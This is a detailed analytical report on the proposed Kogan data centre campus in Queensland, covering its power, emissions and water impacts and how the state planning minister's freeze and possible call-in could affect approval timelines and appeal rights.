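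To address this, the developer proposes in its application to install battery-backed equipment that conditions the power supply, along with backup generators. This should protect the computers, but not necessarily other electricity users. If a network fault made the whole campus switch to its own backup at once, the grid would suddenly lose up to 2 gigawatts of demand and have to cut generation just as fast. Hamilton Locke argues that, with good planning, data centres can support the grid. At Kogan, this could mean agreeing to cut demand or run on batteries when supply is tight.

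The evidence needed is mostly engineering evidence: an hourly demand profile for a very hot day, a study of how the data centre would behave during an electrical fault, and a binding agreement on when it must reduce its load. None of these appears in the reports, though the network companies may have begun some of the work.

### Emissions

The Climate Council estimates that the campus would add 6.6 million tonnes of emissions a year, according to The Queenslander. That is more than three times the indirect emissions that Australian data centres reported for 2024–25, which were roughly 2.0 million tonnes according to Information Age's *AI fuels surge in Australian data centre emissions*.

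Neither AAP nor Howland explains how the Climate Council made its estimate or ranked the campus as the most polluting of the proposed data centres. The estimate can be roughly checked against The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world's largest data centres?*, which puts emissions from 1 gigawatt of continuous coal power at about 6.3 million tonnes a year. At that rate, running the Kogan computers alone on coal would emit about 9 million tonnes a year, and generating the 47 gigawatt-hours a day from coal would emit about 12 million. The Climate Council's figure is lower than both, so it probably assumes a mix of coal and cleaner power.

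The Climate Council's estimate may also assume six buildings, since the council uses the 3.24-gigawatt figure elsewhere. In that case, the four buildings in the application would account for about 4.4 million tonnes. Another reason for caution is that CEFC's modelling puts the extra emissions from all data centre growth across the eastern and southern grid at about 6 million tonnes a year by 2035, less than the Climate Council expects from this one campus. A cleaner grid in 2035 and lower assumed demand could explain the difference.

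The ranking is less informative than the estimate. If every proposal draws on a similar grid, the largest will rank first whatever its design. The ranking does not show that Kogan would pollute more than other centres for the same amount of computing.

Zerra again replies by pointing to the promised renewable contracts. Enough new wind and solar would answer most of the objection, but an on-site gas plant would raise it again. The state would need to know how much of the power comes from new renewables each year, and whether the supply matches demand hour by hour or only over a whole year. If it matches only over a year, the campus could still rely on coal every night.

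### Water use

Objectors doubt that the district can spare the water. Zerra replies that it will cool the computers with air. Liquid would circulate through sealed pipes, carrying the heat to outdoor equipment. Evaporative cooling, by contrast, continually loses water, and The Conversation reports that cooling can take up to 40 million litres a day. Zerra's design would use less water, but air cooling usually needs somewhat more electricity, especially in hot weather.

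According to w.media, one completed building would use 16.5 kilolitres (16,500 litres) of water a day, including 10.6 kilolitres of drinking water. Real Estate Source also gives the 16.5 kilolitre figure per building, but Craze applies it to the whole centre, which is probably a misreading. At that rate, four buildings would use 66 kilolitres a day, or about 24 megalitres (24 million litres) a year. w.media also gives an annual figure of 4.8 megalitres per building, which is inconsistent with its daily figure, equivalent to 6.0 megalitres a year.

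The forecast is low even for an air-cooled centre. The NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere's biggest data centre gets the green light* gives a target of 0.01 litres per kilowatt-hour for an approved centre with air-based cooling, while the Kogan forecast is about 0.002. At the New South Wales rate, four buildings would need about 346 kilolitres a day, five times the forecast. The forecast equals about 47 litres a day for each of the 1,400 permanent workers, so it may be mostly water for taps and toilets. That is possible if the cooling system is fully sealed, but the state should ask for the measured water use of a similar centre in a similar climate.

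The assessment allows for construction to use 322 kilolitres of water a day at the peak, plus up to 200 more for dust control and other building work. A year at that rate would total about 190 megalitres, nearly eight times what the finished campus would use in a year. The 322 kilolitres equals about 215 litres a day for each resident of the workers' village, so the village may account for most of it. Each building would also need a one-time supply of 26.9 megalitres to flush and fill its cooling system.

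### Drought and local supply

Zerra's plan to rely mainly on rainwater for daily operation looks feasible in an ordinary year. If the first building has a single storey, its roof would cover 36,000 square metres and collect about 21 megalitres from 600 millimetres of rain, against a need of 6 megalitres. In a severe drought that surplus could disappear, particularly if the building has two storeys and so half the roof area.

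Rainwater from the roofs can't supply most of the construction work, because the roofs are built late. Water for that work would have to come from the existing dam, trucks, bores or a new pipeline, and the reports don't specify which. They also give no volume for the dam or for storage tanks, and no plan for a drought long enough to empty both.

Zerra may use less water than the feedlot now on the land. A feedlot animal drinks roughly 40 litres a day, so 24,000 cattle would need about 960 kilolitres a day, well above even the construction peak. The district would save water only if the cattle do not move elsewhere within it and the feedlot's water rights do not go to another user.

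Balmain's point about population is perhaps stronger than her point about the data centre itself. If all 1,400 permanent workers moved to the district with families, about 3,500 people using 200 litres each would need 700 kilolitres a day, roughly ten times the campus's own forecast. That is an upper limit, since some workers will already live there. Most of the extra demand would fall on town supplies, which are not plentiful. Business View Oceania (2024) reports that the council already relies partly on desalination, most recently to treat water from the Great Artesian Basin, the underground reserve beneath much of inland eastern Australia. Craze reports that the council received A$4.17 million from the state this year for water infrastructure in Dalby, but the coverage does not give the town's spare capacity.

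In June the Climate Council (2026) called for data centres to disclose more about their water and energy use. At Kogan, the most useful document would be a monthly water budget that covers construction, the filling of each cooling system and a repeat of the 2019 drought, and that identifies the source of all the water. The state or the local council could then specify the cooling method as a condition of approval, because a later change to evaporative cooling would invalidate the present forecast.

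## How earlier freezes and call-ins ended

Bleijie has frozen live applications at least once before, in January 2025, and the state later approved all three wind farms involved. Among the applications he has called in, he refused one wind farm and approved two tourism projects. Two other developers gave up, and several applications have no reported decision.

### The three frozen wind farms

The four-month freeze of 16 January 2025 covered three wind farms that SARA was assessing: Bungaban (up to 204 turbines), Wongalee (up to 175, near Hughenden in north Queensland) and Theodore (up to 170, in central Queensland).

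He released Bungaban after seven weeks, on 5 March. In the Queensland Government Gazette he wrote that he had received additional information about the project and was satisfied that the applicant had consulted the community, the councils and other interested parties extensively. He was also satisfied that the applicant could provide enough information for an informed assessment, including information about decommissioning the wind farm site and the impacts of housing the workforce on site. On 4 April he released Wongalee for almost the same reasons.

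Bleijie probably took those subjects from rules he had changed during the freeze. On 3 February the government made new wind-farm applications impact assessable and introduced a new state code, with specific tests for workers' accommodation and stricter ones for decommissioning. The frozen projects remained code assessable, but he seems to have considered how they would perform on some of the new tests before releasing them. The check was loose, since he was satisfied that the applicants "can provide" the information, which doesn't mean they had. He attached no conditions to either release, although section 95 allowed him to.

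SARA approved Bungaban on 21 March and Wongalee on 13 May, according to Pinsent Masons' *Queensland Moonlight Range wind farm project approval reversed by state minister*. The Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning told parliament that Bungaban's approval came with conditions, but did not list them.

Bleijie let the freeze on Theodore run its full four months, after which the assessment resumed and the developer, RWE, received state approval on 23 June, according to *Theodore Wind Farm*, a project page from the federal agency NZEA. The approval came about five weeks after the freeze ended.

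Bleijie gave land clearing as one reason for the freeze, but the amount of clearing does not explain the order in which he released the projects. Bungaban, which he released first, would clear only 6.7 hectares of native vegetation. However, he also released Wongalee early, although it would clear 2,172 hectares, more than Theodore's 1,932.

Important customers may have helped the Bungaban and Theodore wind projects win approval. Bungaban had a power purchase agreement to supply Rio Tinto's smelter and refinery at Gladstone, which Renew Economy's *Flicker of hope as LNP allows first of four frozen wind projects* describes as the biggest yet seen in Australia. Renew Economy's *Queensland LNP approves another massive wind project* suggests that RWE's understanding with the state-owned generator Stanwell may have been an advantage for Theodore. Neither arrangement appears in Bleijie's published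 reasons. The Digital Park also has a prominent customer, Anthropic.

The freeze was a small part of the wind farms' total wait. Theodore did not get federal environmental approval until July 2026, and Wongalee got it that September (Pattanaik, 2026, *Windlab’s Wongalee wind farm secures EPBC approval*). The Digital Park has already finished with the federal environment process, so a pause in the state process is more likely to delay its construction.

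### Moonlight Range

On 16 January 2025, the day he froze the other three projects, Bleijie gave a proposed call-in notice for the Moonlight Range wind farm, west of Rockhampton. He could not have frozen it, because SARA had already approved it on 5 December 2024. Press reports often count it as a fourth frozen project, which would make the record three approvals out of four instead of three out of three.

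The A$1 billion project would have had 88 turbines. Bleijie allowed 40 business days for representations and received 554. He called in the application on 8 April and refused it on 22 May, a little over four months after the first notice.

Bleijie's reasons, in the Queensland Government's *Decision Notice* (2025), show how rules made after an application can lead to its refusal. His department advised that the wind farm complied, subject to conditions, with both versions of the state code that SARA had considered. He called those versions outdated, gave them limited weight and applied the version that took effect on 3 February, two months after the approval. He also cited the intent of a community-benefit bill that parliament had not yet passed.

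Judged that way, the wind farm failed mainly on housing and consultation. It had no on-site accommodation for its 300 construction workers, and the developer was not certain to secure the two sites it was pursuing in Rockhampton and Gracemere. Bleijie found the developer's community engagement "minimal and insufficient" and noted that it had no agreement with the local council on managing social impacts. Of the 142 representations from local residents, 88 per cent opposed the project. Bleijie concluded that approval conditions could not fix the problems.

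These are similar to the issues on which he had been satisfied for Bungaban and Wongalee. The Digital Park would do better than Moonlight Range on housing because its plans include a workers' village, but like Moonlight Range, it has no agreement with its council.

The developer said it was extremely disappointed and "respectfully disagrees" with the reasons for the refusal, and others in the industry called it "highly political", according to Renew Economy's *Industry slams axing of $1 billion wind farm as “highly political”*. There is no report that the developer sought judicial review, the only challenge open to it.

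### Coochin Creek

Bleijie used call-ins to approve two projects at Coochin Creek, near Caloundra on the Sunshine Coast, that state planning officials had advised against. Sunshine Coast Council had been considering both proposals, which came from the Comiskey Group, a family company that runs hotels and entertainment venues.

The first was a tourist park with 75 cabins and 75 camp sites, beside internationally recognised wetlands. The council strongly opposed it, according to Isaacs in *Minister signals rare intervention in Coochin Creek development*. On 22 April 2025 Bleijie gave notice that he proposed to call in the application. He received 21 representations and called it in on 11 June. In August SARA advised that there was "not an overriding need in the public interest" for the park, Sunshine Coast News reported. A further public consultation ran from 24 October to 17 November. Between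 then and mid-February 2026, Bleijie approved the park with conditions that he said would protect the site's environmental values.

The second was Coochin Fields, a festival site for up to 35,000 people a day. SARA rejected it on 22 April 2025, the day of the tourist-park notice. Bleijie proposed a call-in on 16 May, received 29 representations and took over the application on 9 July. SARA again recommended refusal because the project did not comply with planning regulations, and ten community groups backed that advice. The Queensland Government announced its approval on 13 February 2026 in *Major events destination set to boost Sunshine Coast tourism*, which presents the site as part of the state's tourism strategy.

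Bleijie reached the opposite result to SARA in each of the three call-ins he is known to have decided. He refused Moonlight Range, which SARA had approved, and approved both Coochin Creek projects, which SARA had advised against. After the January freeze, however, he left the decisions to SARA.

### Other call-ins

Two more wind farms, both in the Western Downs, show how long a call-in can last. In March 2025 Bleijie gave proposed call-in notices for the Marmadua Energy Park, with up to 110 turbines, and the Middle Creek Energy Hub, with 183. He then called in both, though he could have frozen them as he had the others, since neither had been decided. Both were still waiting for a decision at the end of September 2026, according to *Final turbine goes up at huge Queensland wind farm* (Vorrath, 2026).

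Part of the delay comes from the questions the minister sent the developers, including Middle Creek's owner, Cubico. *Wind and battery project called in by LNP trims turbines by 10* (Williamson, 2026) reports that Cubico has since lodged a revised application for a called-in project. The application has ten fewer turbines, 3,429 pages of extra information and six letters of support. A call-in can lead a developer to change its plans, though this one has gone more than a year and a half without a decision.

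Bleijie has also intervened in three large battery projects. Councils in Mackay and Rockhampton had deferred decisions on the Pleystowe and Capricorn batteries in late 2025, and the developers went to the Planning and Environment Court, according to Mackay and Whitsunday Life's *Local Input Sought On Pleystowe And Capricorn Battery Storage Plans* (2026). Bleijie proposed call-ins in January 2026 and took over both applications in March. Pleystowe's developer then dropped the project. The reports give no final result for Capricorn or for the third battery, near Bundaberg, where he proposed a call-in in February.

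The Reedy Creek quarry on the Gold Coast is the closest of these cases to the Digital Park in planning category. It was a large, impact-assessable industrial project before a council, and it met heavy local opposition. Bleijie proposed a call-in on 16 February 2026, received more than 2,900 submissions and called in the application the next month. The developer, Boral, withdrew the application before he announced a decision. On 8 May he removed the planning overlay that had favoured a quarry there (Queensland Government, *Crisafulli Government permanently blocks Reedy Creek quarry*, 2026).

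The lengths in the table show how long each freeze lasted and, for call-ins, the time from the proposed notice to the result.

| Project | Power used | Original decision-maker | Dates | Length of the pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bungaban wind farm | Direction | SARA | Frozen 16 January 2025; released 5 March | 7 weeks | Approved 21 March 2025 |
| Wongalee wind farm | Direction | SARA | Frozen 16 January 2025; released 4 April | 11 weeks | Approved 13 May 2025 |
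| Theodore wind farm | Direction | SARA | Frozen 16 January 2025; expired 16 May | 4 months | Approved 23 June 2025 |
| Moonlight Range wind farm | Call-in | SARA, which had approved it | Notice 16 January 2025; called in 8 April | 4 months | Refused 22 May 2025 |
| Marmadua and Middle Creek wind farms | Call-in | SARA | Notices March 2025; called in later that year | Over 18 months | Undecided in late September 2026 |
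| Coochin Creek tourist park | Call-in | Sunshine Coast Council | Notice 22 April 2025; called in 11 June | 7 to 10 months | Approved by mid-February 2026 |
| Coochin Fields festival site | Call-in | Sunshine Coast Council | Notice 16 May 2025; called in 9 July | 9 months | Approval announced 13 February 2026 |
| Pleystowe battery | Call-in | Mackay council | Notice January 2026; called in March | Not reported | Dropped by developer |
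| Capricorn battery | Call-in | Rockhampton council | Notice January 2026; called in March | Not reported | None reported |
| Bundaberg battery | Proposed call-in | Local council | Notice February 2026 | Not reported | None reported |
| Reedy Creek quarry | Call-in | Gold Coast council | Notice 16 February 2026; called in March | Under 3 months | Withdrawn by developer |

### A step towards refusal, or a way to settle conditions

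People who see a freeze as a step towards refusal can point to Moonlight Range, where Bleijie changed the rules and then refused a project that had met the old ones. He is again writing rules while an application is pending. Reedy Creek and Pleystowe show that delay and uncertainty can also end a project without a formal refusal.

But Bleijie did not follow that course with the projects he froze. The new wind-farm code took effect less than three weeks into the freeze, leaving him more than three months to call in Bungaban, Wongalee or Theodore and judge them against it, but he called in none of them. He also had a political reason to refuse them, because his party had promised before the election to introduce tougher approvals for wind farms. If a freeze did not lead to refusal there, it is weak evidence that the government will refuse a project in an industry it says it wants.

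The other reading is that a freeze gives the minister time to settle his concerns before an approval. His release notices partly support this, since he wrote that he had received more information and was satisfied about consultation, workers' accommodation and decommissioning. But he identified no change to the design of any of the three wind farms, and SARA might have approved them all on similar terms without a pause. The wind farms are therefore better evidence that a project can survive a freeze than that a freeze produces stronger conditions.

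They also offer limited guidance for Kogan. One order froze all three applications, so they are closer to a single example than to three independent ones. SARA, which decided the wind farm applications, is part of the minister's own department, whereas an elected council will decide the Digital Park unless he calls it in.

The largest difference between the Digital Park at Kogan and the frozen wind farms is public opposition. The wind farms had no formal public notification, so Bleijie could praise the amount of consultation without having to weigh hundreds of submissions. The Digital Park has already drawn roughly 600, nearly all critical. Among his call-ins, the two projects he approved drew 21 and 29 representations at the proposal stage. Moonlight Range drew 554, Pleystowe 733 and Reedy Creek more than 2,900, and none of those three went ahead. The Digital Park's total looks more like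 theirs than those of the approved projects.

That pattern comes from only five cases, and representations about a call-in address a different question from submissions on a development. The type of project may explain the pattern just as well. The government was promoting tourism when it approved the Coochin Creek projects against the advice of its own planners. No call-in with a known result involved both an industry the government wanted to attract and opposition on the scale seen at Kogan.

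Bleijie has also been inconsistent about applying new rules to old applications. In the Queensland Government's *Fresh Start for Queensland*, issued on 18 March 2025, he promised public consultation on wind farms "irrespective of whether they were lodged before or after the regulatory change". Less than two weeks earlier, he had released Bungaban without requiring public notification, and he did the same for Wongalee in April.

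## When the pause ends and what can follow

The pause ends on Thursday 25 February 2027, and the council can decide the application from the next day unless Bleijie has called it in by then. A decision is unlikely to settle the matter at once, because a council approval can be appealed and the other options mostly take longer.

### Counting the 60 business days

Bleijie gazetted the November order on a Friday. His January 2025 wind-farm direction, printed in the Queensland Government Gazette, started the freeze "after the date this direction was gazetted". If the November order used the same wording, the first day of the pause was Monday 30 November.

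| Month | Weekdays | Public holidays on weekdays | Business days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November (30th only) | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| December | 23 | Christmas Day; 28 December, for Boxing Day | 21 | 22 |
| January | 21 | New Year's Day; Australia Day | 19 | 41 |
| February (to the 25th) | 19 | None | 19 | 60 |

The Queensland Government's *Development Assessment Rules* (2024) explains that section 53(12) of the Planning Act excludes the days from 20 December to 5 January only for public notification. The aim is to stop a comment period from running while people are on holiday. Public notification of the Digital Park closed on 11 November, so the exclusion does not affect when the pause ends. If it did, it would remove nine more business days from the count and move the end to 10 March.

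Queensland's information regulator, the OIC, gives "business day" its ordinary meaning under two other Acts. Its *2025 Christmas closure timeframes under the RTI and IP Act* (2025) tells agencies to count every weekday over Christmas except public holidays, even if their offices are closed. Bleijie could have defined the term differently in his notice, but there is no report that he did, so 25 February is the date to use.

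### If the freeze runs out

The council's process restarts on Friday 26 February, the earliest day it could vote. Its deadline would probably fall between early April and early May. Under the state's assessment rules, a council has 35 business days to decide, less up to 10 for any time it spent preparing a request for information. Before that period starts, the developer has 10 business days to confirm that it notified the public properly, and the council can take another 10 to consider the submissions. By 27 November, 12 business days after notification closed, the council had probably used little of its decision period, so it should have roughly 25 to 44 business days left.

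Mayor Smith said before the order that the council had no deadline, according to Sean. The council does have a formal deadline, but in practice it constrains the council little. WDDP can agree to extend it, and if the council misses it, WDDP's remedy is to treat the application as refused and appeal.

The council can approve the project, refuse it or approve it in part. Partial approval could suit Kogan, since only the first building has a tenant.

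Submitters and WDDP can both appeal on the merits. Each has 20 business days to do so, with WDDP's period coming first, according to LawRight's *Actions in Respect of Planning and Environment*. If the council approved the campus on 26 February and sent its notices promptly, submitters could appeal until about the end of April, or until early July if the approval came in early May. WDDP can suspend its appeal period for up to 20 business days while it asks the council for changes, as Queensland Government's *Change representations* (2021) describes.

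Submitters can challenge the approval or its conditions, but only for the impact assessable part of the project, according to the Queensland Government's *Public notification of development applications and change applications*. A group that accepted the campus but wanted a stricter water limit could therefore appeal for that limit alone.

Construction could not normally start until any appeal was over. Neither the official guidance nor Gadens gives a typical length for an appeal. A case with expert evidence on electricity, water and traffic would probably take many months, and might well take more than a year. In the Ebenezer judicial review, which did not reopen the planning merits, the judgment came over 15 months after the call-in.

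### If Bleijie releases the application or sets a deadline

Bleijie can end the freeze early with a further direction, as he did for two of the three wind farms, Bungaban and Wongalee. He gave officials 20 business days to decide on Bungaban and, according to the Queensland Government list of directions, 26 to decide on Wongalee. SARA approved Bungaban on the last day of its original decision period and Wongalee a few days before the new deadline.

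An early release would have to come soon to make much difference at Kogan. Bungaban's release took seven weeks, and the same wait at Kogan would end on 15 January. The council's deadline, twenty business days later, would be 15 February, only ten days before the freeze expires. The council could vote sooner, but with several hundred critical submissions it has little reason to rush.

A deadline may be more useful to the developer after the freeze than during it. If Bleijie ordered a decision on 26 February, the shortest period he could set would end on 30 March. The council and WDDP could not extend that period by agreement, although they can extend the ordinary one that way.

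The council would still make the decision, and both sides could still appeal. If Bleijie also directed the council to impose particular conditions, WDDP could not ask the council to change them after approval.

### If Bleijie calls it in

The call-in notice has to reach the parties by 25 February, which limits how late Bleijie can propose a call-in. If he allowed the minimum five business days for representations, he could propose one as late as 17 February, but he would have a single day to consider them. If he allowed ten business days, as he did for the Reedy Creek quarry, the last date would be 10 February. To allow ten days and keep the full 20 business days to decide, he would have to give the proposed notice by 13 January.

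The minister's record suggests the earlier date. At Coochin Creek, he took about seven weeks from the proposed notice to the call-in for the tourist park, and slightly longer for the festival site. At that pace, he would have to start at Kogan by about 6 January.

Bleijie would then decide the application himself. If he called it in on the last day and restarted it at the decision stage, the ordinary period of 30 business days would end on 12 April, and the extended period of 50 would end on 12 May. Restarting it before public notification would add at least 15 business days for new submissions, plus time to consider them.

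Those dates are deadlines, so he could decide sooner, but his past call-ins have been slow. The quickest known decision, on Moonlight Range, came a little over four months after the proposed notice. At that pace, a notice on 13 January would lead to a decision in the second half of May. The Coochin Fields festival site took nine months, which would put this decision in October. Two wind farms in the Western Downs had waited more than 18 months when last reported.

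Neither WDDP nor the submitters could appeal on the merits. They could still seek judicial review, but a court case does not normally suspend the decision, so it need not delay construction.

### If new state rules catch the application

New rules could be mild, setting standards that the council may weigh when it decides. The timetable would then be much the same as if the freeze had run out. New rules could also end the current application.

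Energy-Storage.news' *Queensland government says it, not councils, will decide on battery storage projects* reports that when the government's new rules took effect on 12 December 2025, applications for large batteries that councils had accepted but not decided became "not properly made". Those developers lost their place in the queue even though their applications had been valid when they lodged them. The Digital Park's application has also been accepted but not decided, so it is in the same position for as long as the freeze lasts.

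If the government copied those terms, WDDP would probably have to complete a social impact assessment, sign an agreement with the council and lodge a new application with SARA. The council has some experience with such agreements, having signed one with the battery developer Eku Energy by October 2026. But the council had held the first application for 103 days without a decision when Bleijie froze it. Even if WDDP finished the preliminary steps by the middle of 2027, a second application would, at that pace, not be ready for a decision until late that year, and 2028 seems more likely.

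Submitters and WDDP could presumably appeal SARA's decision, as they can for wind farms, unless the government wrote the data-centre rules differently. An appeal could delay a final result until well into 2028 or later.

### If the developer changes or withdraws the application

WDDP may change its application at any time before the decision. A minor change need not cause any delay. After a larger change, WDDP normally has to notify the public again, unless the council is satisfied that the change is unlikely to attract a submission or the change deals only with something a submitter raised.

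The second exception could help at Kogan. Submitters have complained about water and power, so WDDP could offer larger storage tanks or a firm limit on the power it draws, and perhaps avoid a second round of notification. Adding the fifth and sixth buildings from HDR's electrical design would be much harder to fit within the exception.

If the council required new notification, the comment period would last at least 15 business days and the council's decision period would restart. The freeze has stopped the formal process, so notification probably could not begin before 26 February. The council could then decide in late March at the earliest, or around 10 June if everyone used all the time allowed. Both sides could still appeal the decision.

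If WDDP withdrew its application, there would be nothing left to decide or appeal, but it could still pursue the campus by lodging a new one. If the new application were similar and lodged within a year, the submissions already made would count for it, so residents would not have to write again to keep their right of appeal. WDDP might withdraw and reapply if the new rules would make it start again anyway.

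### Speed against the right to appeal

| Path | Who decides | Likely decision date | Appeal on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze runs out | Council | 26 February to early May 2027 | WDDP and submitters |
| Early release or set deadline | Council | January to March 2027 | WDDP and submitters |
| Call-in | Planning Minister | May to October 2027 at the pace of past cases, possibly later | None |
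| New rules void the application | Probably SARA | Late 2027 or 2028 | Probably WDDP and submitters |
| Change that needs new notification | Council | Late March to mid-June 2027 | WDDP and submitters |
| Withdrawal | Nobody | None | None |

The council would almost certainly decide sooner than the minister, but the date after which nobody can overturn the approval on its merits matters more to a developer that wants to build.

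Suppose the council approved the campus at the end of March and a submitter appealed in late May. A call-in proposed in mid-January and decided as quickly as Coochin Fields was would finish in mid-October. If the appeal lasted longer than about five months, the call-in would have led to a final approval sooner. With this many submitters, and campaign groups that could help pay for a case, WDDP has to expect at least one appeal.

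A call-in is also riskier for WDDP, which could not appeal a refusal on the merits. Residents could not appeal an approval on the merits either.

The government also has to choose early, because from 26 February Bleijie can no longer use a call-in to save an approval that is being challenged in the Planning and Environment Court.

### Approval, conditions or refusal

The order has made it less likely that the council will quickly approve the project on the terms WDDP first proposed. Bleijie has named electricity and water as reasons to wait, and the council would find it awkward to approve the campus in March without addressing both. In a statement quoted by The Queenslander, Smith also asked that "appropriate solutions are proposed" before a decision. That puts some of the work on the developer, and it suggests the mayor may expect to approve the project with stricter conditions.

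The order most favours approval with conditions. The council can impose conditions, and Bleijie can direct it to do so. State agencies may also be able to require them, since some referral agencies, often SARA, can tell a council to impose conditions or refuse an application. A new or amended response from one of these agencies generally restarts the council's decision period. A call-in can also lead to conditional approval. EDO describes such approvals as common, citing the "Jewel" development at Bargara, near a turtle nesting area, where the minister cut a nine-storey proposal to six storeys and required lighting that would disturb the turtles less. A similar decision at Kogan might approve one or two buildings and make the rest depend on new power supply.

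The order's effect on the risk of refusal is harder to judge. It gives the state time to call in the project or to write a test of community support that the project could fail. But Bleijie already had the power to do both, and the three wind farms he froze all won approval. A bigger danger for Zerra is that the campus is never refused but still doesn't go ahead, because the rules require it to start again or because Anthropic finds capacity elsewhere in the meantime.

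### The 2027 start

Even on the fastest realistic path, Anthropic would find it very difficult to start using the first stage in 2027. If the council approved the project on 26 February and nobody appealed, WDDP could start building from about the end of April, leaving eight months of 2027 to complete a 36,000-square-metre building and its substation. Zerra plans four stages over four to six years, or 12 to 18 months for each if it builds them one after another. On that schedule, the first building would open roughly between late April and late October 2028.

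The freeze is only part of the reason. If the council had approved the campus in the first week of December, the appeal periods would have run until early February 2027, and a 12-month build would still have finished in 2028. The 2027 target always seems to have depended on unusually fast construction or on opening part of the building early. The freeze takes about three months from a schedule that had no time to spare. A merits appeal or a slow call-in would rule out 2027.

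### Dates to watch

The clearest early sign would be a proposed call-in notice, which would probably come between early January and 10 February. Bleijie must notify every submitter he knows of, and the Queensland Government lists proposed call-ins on its website. Requests from local members of parliament may come first. At Reedy Creek, the government announced its notice a week after three members had asked for one, according to a statement by Ros Bates, one of the three. If 17 February passes without a notice, a call-in is very unlikely unless Bleijie orders a second freeze and argues that it gives him more time.

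The state's data-centre rules should appear before 25 February if the government keeps to its plan. The transitional terms will matter most for Kogan because they will determine what happens to undecided applications.

Bleijie's report to parliament on the November order may come too late to help anyone predict the result. Parliament usually sits only three days in a sitting week, so the deadline of 14 sitting days could easily fall in April or May.

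The federal standards are due to become law in early 2027. If the bill exempts projects with planning approval, WDDP would have a reason to press the council for a quick vote, but the date of approval would matter less if the bill covers every centre not yet operating. The federal plan reported by The New Daily would also keep data centres away from prime agricultural land. The Kogan site is a cattle property inside an industrial zone, so whether that restriction applies to it would depend on how prime agricultural land is defined.
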